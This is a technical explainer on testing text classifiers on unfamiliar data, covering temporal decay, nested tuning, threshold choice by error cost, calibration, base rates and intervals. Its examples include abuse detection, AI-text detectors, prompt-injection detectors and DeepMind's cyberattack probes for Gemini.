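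$$\text{decay} = \text{mean}_i \, M_{ii} - \text{mean}_{j>i} \, M_{ij}$$

The study tested this on scientific papers from 2000 to 2025, using seven subject categories from the preprint site arXiv. The four families of models trained for the study started with average AUROCs of about 0.97 to 0.98 and lost around 0.03 on later papers. Two of the pre-trained encoders lost about 0.07.

When the same study tested models that predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, those with the lowest error in the training period decayed fastest. The squared error of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, rose by up to 0.128, to about 0.82. The error of the simplest networks, which ignore word order, started at about 0.76 and rose by at least 0.075. The recurrent networks still had slightly lower error on average across all the later periods, so faster decay alone was not a reason to choose the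 simpler model.

All the models that Holzinger and Colletti trained themselves used text vectors from RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. A classifier trained on papers up to 2005 therefore used an encoder that had learned from later text. This leakage probably makes the measured decay too small. The same problem affects anyone who fine-tunes or prompts a language model and tests it on a period before the end of its pre-training data.

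### How fast text classifiers decay

Some classifiers decay much faster than the arXiv ones. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) used a classifier to predict which questions on Stack Exchange forums would attract engagement. Over 52 weeks without updates, the classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. What attracts forum users depends on who they are and what they have already seen, so it changes more than the subject of a physics paper does.

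Decay can also affect one class more than another. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on scientific abstracts written by people. A supervised detector wrongly labelled 2.3% of the sentences from 2010 as AI-written, and 15.1% of those from 2020, because human writing had changed. In *Hatevolution* (2025), most language models became worse at recognising hateful posts between 2017 and 2022 and better at recognising harmless ones, so overall accuracy could have hidden much of the change. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which testing on later data, instead of a random split, lowered performance mainly on the rarer classes.

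Adding more old data does not always help. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) compared training on a fixed six-month window with training on all earlier months. Scores fell in the second half of 2022 with both methods.

A classifier may score low on a distant period simply because that period is hard to classify. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, labelled 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. They tested several classifiers, including one trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023, on each year's tweets.

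| F1 by year of the tweets | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 | 57.9% | 57.3% | 65.2% | 90.9% | 88.4% |
| Trained on ParsHate tweets from every year | 64.0% | 66.9% | 77.3% | 86.6% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5, prompted without examples | 59.9% | 56.4% | 50.6% | 69.7% | 90.6% |

The first row shows a drop of more than 30 points between 2022 and 2013, but most of it seems to come from the early tweets being harder to classify, not from decay. The classifier in the second row had training tweets from 2013 and still scored 26 points lower on that year than on 2022. GPT-5, which got no training tweets, shows a similar difference. Bokaei and colleagues found a more varied vocabulary in the early years, and fewer of the tweets were hateful. Their test also runs backwards in time, whereas a classifier in use has to classify later texts.

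Thomas and colleagues found a way to separate difficulty from age. They trained a language model with 411 million parameters on web text from each year separately, and measured its loss L(s, t) after training on year s and testing on year t. They then subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

This is the same comparison as reading down a column of the matrix. The excess loss grew steadily with the number of years between training and test. It was also larger when the model was trained on earlier text and tested on later text than the reverse. These are losses in predicting text, and the study does not convert them into classification errors, but they show that the language had changed.

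### Which period to test on

Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, many of them classification tasks. They used each model's past scores to predict its score in the following year. The average error was about a third smaller when they used only the most recent year's score than when they used the mean of all past years. With monthly data, it was about a fifth smaller.

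Whether performance rose or fell on newer texts depended on the task. Two GPT-5.6 models did worse on newer papers when predicting scientific citations, but better on newer articles when answering questions about the news. A team therefore cannot adjust an old score by subtracting a standard yearly loss. It needs dated texts from several periods. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however one splits it.

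If the classifier's accuracy on the company's chat sample falls from the oldest week to the newest, the newest week is probably a better guide to the next week than the 70% average, though a less precise one. If the 2,000 lines are spread evenly over eight weeks, each week has 250 lines, and its accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The company would need to label more lines from the latest weeks to tell a real decline from chance.

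## Fixing the model and the threshold before the test

Newly labelled chat lines are a fair test only if nobody uses them to choose the classifier. Suppose the team trains twenty versions, runs them all on the 2,000 lines and reports the best score. If the true accuracy of all twenty were 70%, luck alone could raise the best score to about 72%.

A larger sample reduces the effect of luck but doesn't solve the other problem. One of the twenty versions may really suit this game's chat, perhaps because it ignores capital letters. Its higher score is then correct for this game, but the team needed labelled chat to find that version, so the score no longer estimates how well the company would do on a source without labels. The same problem arises if the team uses the test lines to choose a stopping point, a random seed, a prompt or a threshold.

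Tuning on the game's own chat is often sensible. If the lines cover eight weeks, the company can tune on the first five and test on the last three. That gives a fair estimate for this game, but it is not an out-of-domain test, and the result may not hold for the next game.

### Tuning on one source and testing on another

To choose a classifier and also test it out of domain, a team can use a nested procedure:

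1. Set one source aside for testing.
2. Set a second source aside for tuning, and train every candidate on the rest.
3. Score the candidates on the tuning source. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each source except the test source has been the tuning source, then keep the candidate with the best average.
4. Choose the threshold from the scores on the tuning sources, and retrain the chosen candidate on everything except the test source.
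5. Freeze the weights, threshold, prompt, text cleaning and metric, and run the test once.
6. Start again with another test source, making every choice afresh.

The chosen candidate may differ between rounds, so the test scores measure the whole procedure, including the selection step. If the choice changes in almost every round, the team has little reason to trust it for the next source.

With five sources and four candidates, steps 2 and 3 take 40 training runs, plus five for the retraining. They take 40 rather than 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 because testing on source A and tuning on B uses the same training data as testing on B and tuning on A. Choosing thresholds and prompts requires no extra training. Retraining can shift a classifier's scores slightly, which makes the chosen threshold less suitable. A team that cares more about the threshold than about the extra training data can skip the retraining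 and keep one tuning source out of the training data permanently.

If a team sees the test result, changes something and tests again on the same source, that source has become a tuning source. The company can use its 2,000 lines to work out why accuracy fell to 70%, but it will then need new lines to test the repaired classifier.

### How the selection rule can decide which method wins

By 2020, researchers had proposed many training methods to help image classifiers cope with new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that some papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so they might have used the test data to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven image datasets under three selection rules, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives average accuracy on unfamiliar domains for four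 of the methods.

| Method | Tuned on held-out images from the training domains | Tuned on a left-out training domain | Tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

CORAL and MMD make the features of different domains more alike, while IRM is meant to learn features that let the same final classifier work best in every training domain. IRM ranked eighth of the nine methods when tuned on the training domains and second when tuned on the test domain. A researcher who tuned IRM on test images but tuned ordinary training on held-out images from the training domains would have reported that IRM was 2.2 points better. When both are tuned by the same rule, IRM is between 1.0 point worse and 0.3 points better than ordinary training.

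Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz evaluated each method on the test domain at most twenty times and did not allow early stopping. Even so, tuning on the test domain raised the score of ordinary training by 1.9 points, more than the 1.7-point gap between the best and worst methods under the first rule.

Tuning on a left-out domain did worse than tuning on held-out images from the training domains. Most of the difference comes from one artificial dataset, in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. With ordinary training, the gap was 3.2 points across all seven datasets and 0.8 points across the other six.

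Neither rule uses the test data to select a classifier, but the two may lead to different selections. A tuning source helps if it resembles the texts the classifier will be used on more closely than the training sources do. For the company, chat from another game probably meets that condition, while articles from another news site probably do not.

### Whether the in-distribution score can choose the model

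A separate tuning source would be unnecessary if the best classifier on familiar texts were always the best on unfamiliar ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found something close to this for many image tasks. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar images, $A_{in}$, against its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, $A_{out}$. Before plotting, they applied the inverse of the normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For many pairs of datasets the points then lay close to a straight line:

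$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{out}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{in}) + b$$

The line explained 99.7% of the variance across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a newly collected version of it. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not away from it.

On such a line, the transfer gap can be large, but the model that is most accurate on familiar images is also the most accurate on unfamiliar ones. If a is 1 and b is −1, for example, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar images has 74% on unfamiliar ones, and a model with 98% has 85%. A gain of 3 points on familiar images comes with a gain of 11 points on unfamiliar ones.

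Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one task, models had to recognise tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. In a set of wildlife photographs, models pre-trained on other images followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so researchers could not use in-distribution accuracy to rank models across the two groups.

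Yuan and colleagues looked for the same relation in text when they built BOSS. They varied the model size and the number of training steps, training examples and trainable weights, and found three main patterns.

| Pattern | Tasks | What happens out of domain as the in-distribution score rises | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sentiment, finding names in text, most toxicity sets | The score rises steadily, but by less | What the model learns about the task carries over |
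| Piecewise linear | Question answering | The score rises slowly, then quickly | The model learns shortcuts first and the task later |
| V-shaped | Mainly natural language inference | The score falls, then rises | Middling models rely on word overlap, and better ones rely on it less |

The explanations are conjectures. The V shape in the researchers' main example is also small. Accuracy on ANLI ranges from roughly 28% to 38%, and guessing among three classes gives about 33%, so the V mostly shows accuracy varying around chance.

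One toxicity set, made of Civil Comments texts that a program had altered to make a model fail, did not fit any of the patterns. Classifiers that were more accurate on the original comments did worse on the altered ones. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these classifiers relied more on shortcuts, which the alterations had removed. The company's classifier also learned from news-site comments, so it could have the same problem with abuse that lacks the usual signs.

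Even a good linear fit may not help a team choose between its final candidates. The BOSS lines were fitted to barely trained models as well as fully trained ones, while a team usually chooses among candidates that score within a point of one another. In that narrow range, the scatter around the line can matter more than its slope. For example, the 100 BERT runs on MultiNLI differed by only 1.2 points in distribution but by as much as 66 points on one kind of HANS pair.

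Later studies have found other cases where the relation fails. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) combined wrong labels with a shortcut in two image datasets. Models that were more accurate in distribution were also more accurate outside it when few labels were wrong, but less accurate outside it when many were. On the satellite images, the positive relation held if training stopped before the model had fitted the wrong labels. Text datasets can also combine wrong labels with shortcuts, as RVL-CDIP does.

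Tuning on a single source can also mislead. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compared versions of language models saved at different points in pre-training. The same version could follow memorised patterns on one dataset but not on another. The correlation between datasets was usually low, though higher for larger models. Averaging the weights of five consecutive versions of a 32-billion-parameter model did not remove the fluctuations. Boglioni and colleagues found similarly unstable relations between test sets during fine-tuning. The best stopping point for film reviews may therefore be a poor one for tweets.

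A team can still use in-distribution scores to discard clearly weak candidates, then compare the rest by their average over several tuning sources. Teney and colleagues add that knowledge of the task can provide information that the scores lack. For example, the company's moderators may know that capital letters mean little in chat, which is a reason to prefer a classifier that ignores them.

### Choosing the threshold

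A classifier can rank texts from a new source well even when its threshold is wrong for that source. Fomin calculated the threshold that gave the highest F1 on each held-out dataset of malicious and harmless prompts, and these thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Using the standard threshold of 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on one dataset, 8 on another and less than 1 on two others.

On the pooled held-out data, the best threshold was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848, against 0.793 at 0.5. Finding that threshold required the test labels, so a team could not count on reaching 0.848 with a new dataset. F1 is also a poor target if the class proportions in the test data differ from those in use. In the dataset where the 0.5 threshold lowered the score by 17 points, 95% of the prompts are malicious, so a program that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.97.

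It is better to choose the threshold by the cost of mistakes in use. Let π be the base rate there, $c_{miss}$ the cost of missing a positive text and $c_{alarm}$ the cost of flagging a harmless one. With a threshold τ, the expected cost per text is

$$C(\tau) = \pi\, c_{miss}\,(1 - \text{TPR}(\tau)) + (1-\pi)\, c_{alarm}\,\text{FPR}(\tau)$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The team measures both rates on the tuning source and chooses the τ with the lowest cost. In the company's live chat, there are 199 harmless lines for every abusive one. If missing an abusive line is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one, a point of false positive rate costs about 20 times as much as a point of true positive rate. Maximising accuracy on a half-abusive sample would give the two equal weight, and the resulting threshold would probably be much too low.

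### A worked case: the probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind had to make all these choices for a classifier meant for real use. Their probes use the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The training, validation and test sets share no prompts, and they also differ in the kinds of prompt they contain.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
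|---|---|---|---|
| Short everyday prompts, harmless | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short positive prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short questions about security, harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns, harmless and positive | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts, harmless and positive | No | No | Yes |
| Disguised positive prompts | No | No | Yes |

Even the everyday user prompts in the training set come from a different Google product than those in the validation and test sets. The latter two sets also differ, with non-programming prompts used for validation and programming prompts for the test. If the researchers had chosen the threshold on prompts like those in the test, the measured false positive rate would probably have understated the rate on other kinds of traffic.

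They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on the validation sets:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight is 50 for flagging everyday prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging harmless questions about security. Attacks are very rare, so even a small false positive rate on everyday prompts would affect many users. The researchers considered it acceptable to flag a security question occasionally. The validation data contains no security questions, so the weight of 2 doesn't affect the choice of threshold, only the overall test error, which uses the same weights. When the threshold is chosen, one extra percentage point of false positives counts as much as ten extra percentage points of missed attacks.

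The weight for missed attacks was originally 1. The researchers changed it once, to 5, because the first version led to very high miss rates, and they published the results for both. Under the original weights, the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked eighth, and an attention probe that missed 92% of the long attacks tied with the prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the final weights, Flash ranked first and the attention probe ninth. A team that sets its weights after seeing such a ranking can favour almost any candidate, so it should set them before it sees any test scores, based on the consequences of each kind of error in use.

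#### One hundred seeds

The researchers trained each probe with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with using the seed with the median validation error, this lowered the overall test error by an average of 0.8 points across ten designs. Picking the seed with the lowest test error would have lowered it by 2.1 points. The extra 1.3 points would have been partly luck and partly a fit to the test data that the researchers could not have detected using the validation data.

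The choice of design mattered more. At the median seed, the best design in the researchers' main comparison had a test error of about 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a simple linear probe.

#### From short prompts to long ones

The short attack prompts have fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless ones average more than 900,000. An attention probe computes a value $v_j$ and a weight $e^{a_j}$ for each token. In its simplest form, its score is the weighted average:

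$$s = \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Length can break this. Suppose a prompt contains 20 telling tokens, each with a value of 5 and a weight of 100, and every other token has a value of −1 and a weight of 1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the score is 3.8. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.99, because the harmless tokens together far outweigh the telling ones.

Kramár and colleagues changed the pooling, which is how a probe combines its token values into one score. The probe they selected takes the weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score. In the invented example, that score is 5 at both lengths if the telling tokens are adjacent.

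| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest single values | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention over all tokens, long prompts added to training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

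The validation data could not have revealed the attention probe's failure, because it contained no long prompts. The threshold may explain part of that failure. The probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts either, as one would expect if the scores for all long prompts had fallen. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught more attacks, but choosing it would have required long prompts in the validation data.

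Taking the highest value makes false alarms more likely on long texts, because they give the probe many more chances to produce one. Using the highest single value, the probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens avoided most of those false alarms.

Adding long prompts to the training data also solved the problem, but it made training cost 22 times as much because the internal states for long texts do not all fit in the processors' memory at once. The new pooling achieved nearly the same result with only short prompts in the training data.

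The study's researchers picked their preferred design after comparing test results, so its reported overall error may be slightly too low. They also used some long prompts to guide an automated search through about 2,500 designs, so the long-prompt results are a less independent test of the designs it found. Neither issue could account for the fall in missed attacks from 88% to 3%.

The company's classifier faces the opposite change, from news comments of about 55 words to chat lines of 2 to 4 words. If it scored each text by the highest average over a few tokens, a chat line would have fewer chances to reach the threshold than a comment. A threshold chosen on comments could then be too high for chat. Including some very short texts in the tuning data would help the company discover this before the test.

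### Prompts have to be frozen too

A prompted classifier needs no training, but its developers can fit its prompt to the test data just as they can fit a threshold. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four differently worded prompts and tested each on the same 10,054 inputs. The positive inputs were indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a language model is processing, such as an email.

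| Wording | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Instruction that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three examples included | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Model told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The analyst wording had the highest average of true positive rate and true negative rate, 87%, so a team choosing prompts by that average would pick it. But it flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, which would make it useless for screening email. On the malicious inputs, a fifth wording, which asked the model to reason step by step, never produced an answer that Fomin's program could read.

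Rewording a prompt can reduce both false positives and false negatives, which moving a threshold cannot do. Naming the kind of input more than doubled the true positive rate and also lowered the false positive rate. But when Kramár and colleagues tested nine prompts for Gemini models, none of the new ones did better than the original on both kinds of error. Changing the prompt mostly traded false positives against missed attacks.

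Developers often improve a prompt by reading the classifier's mistakes and adding instructions to prevent them. Those mistakes and any labelled examples in the prompt have to come from the tuning source. If the company copies five abusive lines from its test chat into the prompt, the classifier has seen the game's slang before the test.

Before testing, the team should fix the prompt's wording and examples, the exact version of the language model and the settings for generating answers. It also needs a rule for answers that are neither yes nor no. Counting them as "not abusive" lowers the false positive rate and raises the number of misses, so a team that decides after seeing the results can choose the rule that makes the classifier look better.

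## Measuring errors, base rates and uncertainty

Once the team has frozen its classifier, it can run the test and count the errors. The same counts can look excellent on one metric and terrible on another, and a large test set can make a result look much more certain than it is.

### A high AUROC with few texts caught

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa to detect AI-written text, training one detector on each of four benchmarks and testing every detector on all four. IntelLabs consists of peer reviews, FAID consists of academic writing, and MAGE and MIRAGE mix several kinds of text. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

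| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught 4.2% of the AI-written texts there. The one trained on IntelLabs had a lower AUROC, 0.785, but caught 34.0%. Someone who chose between them by AUROC would pick the detector that caught about an eighth as many AI-written texts.

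Both numbers can be right because AUROC is an average. If TPR(f) is the true positive rate at the threshold that gives a false positive rate of f, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(f)\, df$$

The AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, and those below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average. Suppose 8% of human texts score higher than every AI-written text, and the other 92% score lower than every AI-written text. The AUROC is then 0.92. But to flag only 1% of human texts, the detector needs a threshold within the scores of that top 8%, which is too high to catch any AI-written text. At a false positive rate of 8%, it catches all of it. A detector that catches only 4.2% of AI-written text at a false positive rate of 1% can still have an AUROC as high as 0.99.

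Shen and colleagues trained each of these detectors with a single random seed, so another run could change individual results in the table. But low true positive rates are too common there for differences between seeds to explain them all.

### Near-certain mistakes

In a milder test, the researchers trained on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested on the tenth, holding out each domain in turn. The average AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.982 in distribution. The true positive rate at 1% false positives fell further, from 80.1% to 58.8%.

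The scores show a much worse problem. The detector gave 99.4% of the 10,000 test texts, half of them written by people, a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. Only 69% of these confident predictions were right. Of the 5,000 human-written texts, 3,019 (60.4%) scored at least 0.95, a near-certain prediction that a machine had written them.

Any threshold up to 0.95 would therefore have flagged at least 60% of the human texts. The detector missed few AI-written texts, since the published figures imply that only about 1% of them scored 0.05 or less. AUROC is barely affected by the false positives because it depends only on the order of the scores, and within a domain the AI-written texts mostly scored even closer to 1 than the human ones did.

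### A threshold that requires the test labels

To measure the true positive rate at 1% false positives, researchers sort the human-written test texts by score and set the threshold just below the top 1%. A threshold fixed before the test may give a false positive rate of 60% instead of 1%. The 58.8% in the MAGE test is the share of machine-written texts the detector could have caught if somebody had supplied the right threshold for every new domain.

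Even the 1% false positive rate is imprecise. Each MAGE domain had 500 human-written test texts, so the threshold depends on about five texts with the highest scores. On new texts from the same domain, the rate at that threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%.

The company should first report the true and false positive rates at the threshold it fixed before the test. For game chat, these are 60% and 20%. The company can also report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate to show what a better threshold might achieve.

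When positive texts are rare, the company can find that better threshold using only unlabelled chat. If it sets the threshold to flag 1% of all live chat, it flags at most 1.005% of the harmless lines, because harmless lines are 99.5% of the total. It still needs labelled abuse to measure how much of it the classifier catches.

### Precision at the real base rate

The company's samples were half abusive, while only 0.5% of its live chat is. The true and false positive rates do not depend on that share as long as the texts within each class stay the same, but precision does. With a base rate of π,

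$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The table gives the expected counts for 100,000 messages. The middle column shows what the counts would be if the classifier made no more errors on chat than on news comments.

| Per 100,000 messages | News rates, half abusive | News rates, 0.5% abusive | Chat rates, 0.5% abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 50,000 | 500 | 500 |
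| Abusive messages flagged | 45,500 | 455 | 300 |
| Abusive messages missed | 4,500 | 45 | 200 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 500 | 995 | 19,900 |
| All flags | 46,000 | 1,450 | 20,200 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 31% | 1.5% |

The change in base rate would lower the classifier's precision from 98.9% to 31% even if its error rates stayed the same. The higher error rates on chat lower it further, to 1.5%, so a moderator would have to read about 67 flagged messages to find one that is abusive.

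At the chat error rates, accuracy, by contrast, rises from 70% on the balanced sample to 79.9% on live messages, because live chat contains a larger share of harmless messages, which the classifier labels correctly more often than harmful ones. A program that never flagged anything would label 99.5% of live messages correctly.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a flagged message is abusive are the odds before the flag, multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate:

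$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

In live chat, the odds that a message is abusive are 1 to 199 before it is flagged. A flag multiplies those odds by 91 at the news rates but by only 3 at the chat rates. To be right about half of its flags while catching 60% of the abuse, the classifier would need a false positive rate of 0.3%. At the 1% rate that Shen and colleagues used, precision would be only 23%.

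Lowering a classifier's false positive rate usually makes it miss more of the texts it should catch. Fomin raised the threshold of the Llama probe until its false positive rate on held-out harmless datasets fell from 3.0% to 0.4%. The share of indirect prompt injections the probe caught fell from 60.4% to 20.5%. If 0.5% of inputs were malicious, this change would raise precision from 9% to 20%.

The base rate also varies between places. On Twitch, 0.7% of messages were flagged for *Minecraft* and 4.0% for *Red Dead Redemption 2*. If those were the true shares of abuse, and the company's classifier had the same error rates as on news, its precision would be 39% for *Minecraft* and 79% for *Red Dead Redemption 2*, so a single precision figure for "game chat" would be wrong for both.

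### Scores as probabilities

A score of 0.9 looks like a 90% chance that a text is positive. It is one only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that for every score s, the share of positive texts among those with that score is s:

$$P(y = 1 \mid s(x) = s) = s$$

Calibration matters because it lets the company set the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an abusive line is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag a line whenever the chance of abuse is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. It can follow that rule only if the classifier's scores are correct probabilities for live chat.

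A change in the base rate spoils calibration in a predictable way. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the balanced news sample, and chat differs only in having less abuse. A news score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing those odds by 199 gives the odds in chat, which correspond to a probability of 4%. A score of 0.99 becomes 33%. The company should start flagging at 9%, which corresponds to a news score of 0.95. This correction requires only the two base rates, and it does not change the AUROC because it keeps the scores in the same order.

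Correcting for the base rate is not enough when the texts change too. If the company made only that correction, it would expect 31% of its flags to be right, but only 1.5% would be. The detectors from the MAGE test were wrong in a similar way. On a test set that was half human-written, only about 62% of the texts with scores of at least 0.95 were AI-written.

A common summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

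$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

In the MAGE test, 99.4% of the predictions had a confidence of at least 95%, but only 69% of these were correct, so the calibration error was at least 0.26. Developers can adjust the scores on validation texts until this error is small, but the scores are then calibrated only for the sources of those texts. To calibrate scores for a new source whose texts differ from the validation texts, developers need labelled texts from that source.

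### Forty-one thousand texts or six datasets

Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test included six datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts.

| Dataset | Prompts | Share malicious | Accuracy when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% |
| Deepset | 546 | 37% | 77.7% |
| Jayavibhav | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% |
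| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% |

Together they contain about 41,000 prompts, of which the probe labelled 74.1% correctly. If these are 41,000 independent draws, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.741 \times 0.259}{41{,}000}} = 0.0022$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, giving 74.1% plus or minus 0.4 points. It reflects how much the result would vary with new prompts drawn from the same six datasets in the same proportions, but not how much it would vary with other datasets.

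To answer the second question, the dataset has to be the unit. The six accuracies have a mean of 77.2% and a standard deviation of 11.4 points. With six values, the 95% interval uses 2.57, from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, in place of 1.96:

$$77.2 \pm 2.57 \times \frac{11.4}{\sqrt{6}} = 77.2 \pm 11.9$$

The interval runs from about 65% to 89%, nearly thirty times as wide as the first one. Labelling more prompts from these datasets would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the standard error of the mean comes from differences between datasets. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would fall only from 4.65 to about 4.63 points.

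This interval is for the average accuracy over many datasets. Accuracy on one new dataset is harder to predict, and the same method gives a range from 46% to above 100%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the normal distribution fits these accuracies poorly and the limits are rough.

The wider interval also depends on the assumption that the six datasets resemble a random sample of all the sources where people might use the classifier. They probably do not, because researchers tend to build public datasets around problems they already know about, often with similar methods. The interval may therefore be too narrow or centred on the wrong value, and no formula can correct for that.

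The accuracies do not measure quite the same thing either. Nearly all of BIPIA's prompts are malicious, so its accuracy is mostly a true positive rate. Without BIPIA the mean is 80% and the interval is 67% to 93%. Reporting the true and false positive rates separately for each dataset, with an interval for each, would be better.

Fomin reports a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUROC of 0.912, using a standard method that treats prompts as independent. On the six mixed datasets, the separate AUROCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

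### Intervals for the company's test

The company is in a better position because it wants to know about one source and has a sample from it. If its 2,000 chat lines were independent, the interval for its 70% accuracy would be plus or minus 2 points. But lines from the same match share players, slang and quarrels, so the classifier's mistakes tend to cluster. If each match supplies m lines and the correlation between errors within a match is ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of

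$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 100 matches of 20 lines each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 2,000 lines then provide as much information as about 690 independent lines, and the margin grows to 3.4 points.

The company can use a bootstrap to find such an interval without estimating ρ. It draws 100 matches at random from its 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the accuracy on all their lines. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling single lines instead of whole matches would give the narrow interval again.

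Estimates of precision at a low base rate can be very uncertain, because they depend on the number of false positives in the test, which may be small. The classifier flagged 10 of 1,000 harmless news comments. The actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the actual precision, estimated at 31% in the earlier table, could be anywhere from 49% to 20%. To narrow these ranges, the company should label more harmless texts, since the 910 abusive comments the classifier caught already give a fairly precise estimate of the true positive rate.

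A test with no errors still leaves uncertainty. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/n for p. After 1,000 harmless texts without a false positive, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would produce about 300 false alarms in every 100,000 harmless live messages.

### Comparing detectors under a cap on false positives

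Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose choosing a detector using a policy cap, which is the highest false positive rate the user can accept. The user sets each detector's threshold to meet the cap, then compares how much AI-written text the detectors miss. This avoids comparing scores directly, since 0.8 from one company's detector may not mean the same as 0.8 from another's.

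Their test used 1,992 human-written passages from six public datasets: news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. The researchers chose only passages from before 2020 to make sure people had written them. Four language models each produced a matching set of passages. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 4's passages that each detector missed.

| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
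|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.35% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| OriginalityAI | 23.04% | 13.68% | 0.77% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 2.91% | 2.91% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 99.65% | 99.45% | 96.79% |

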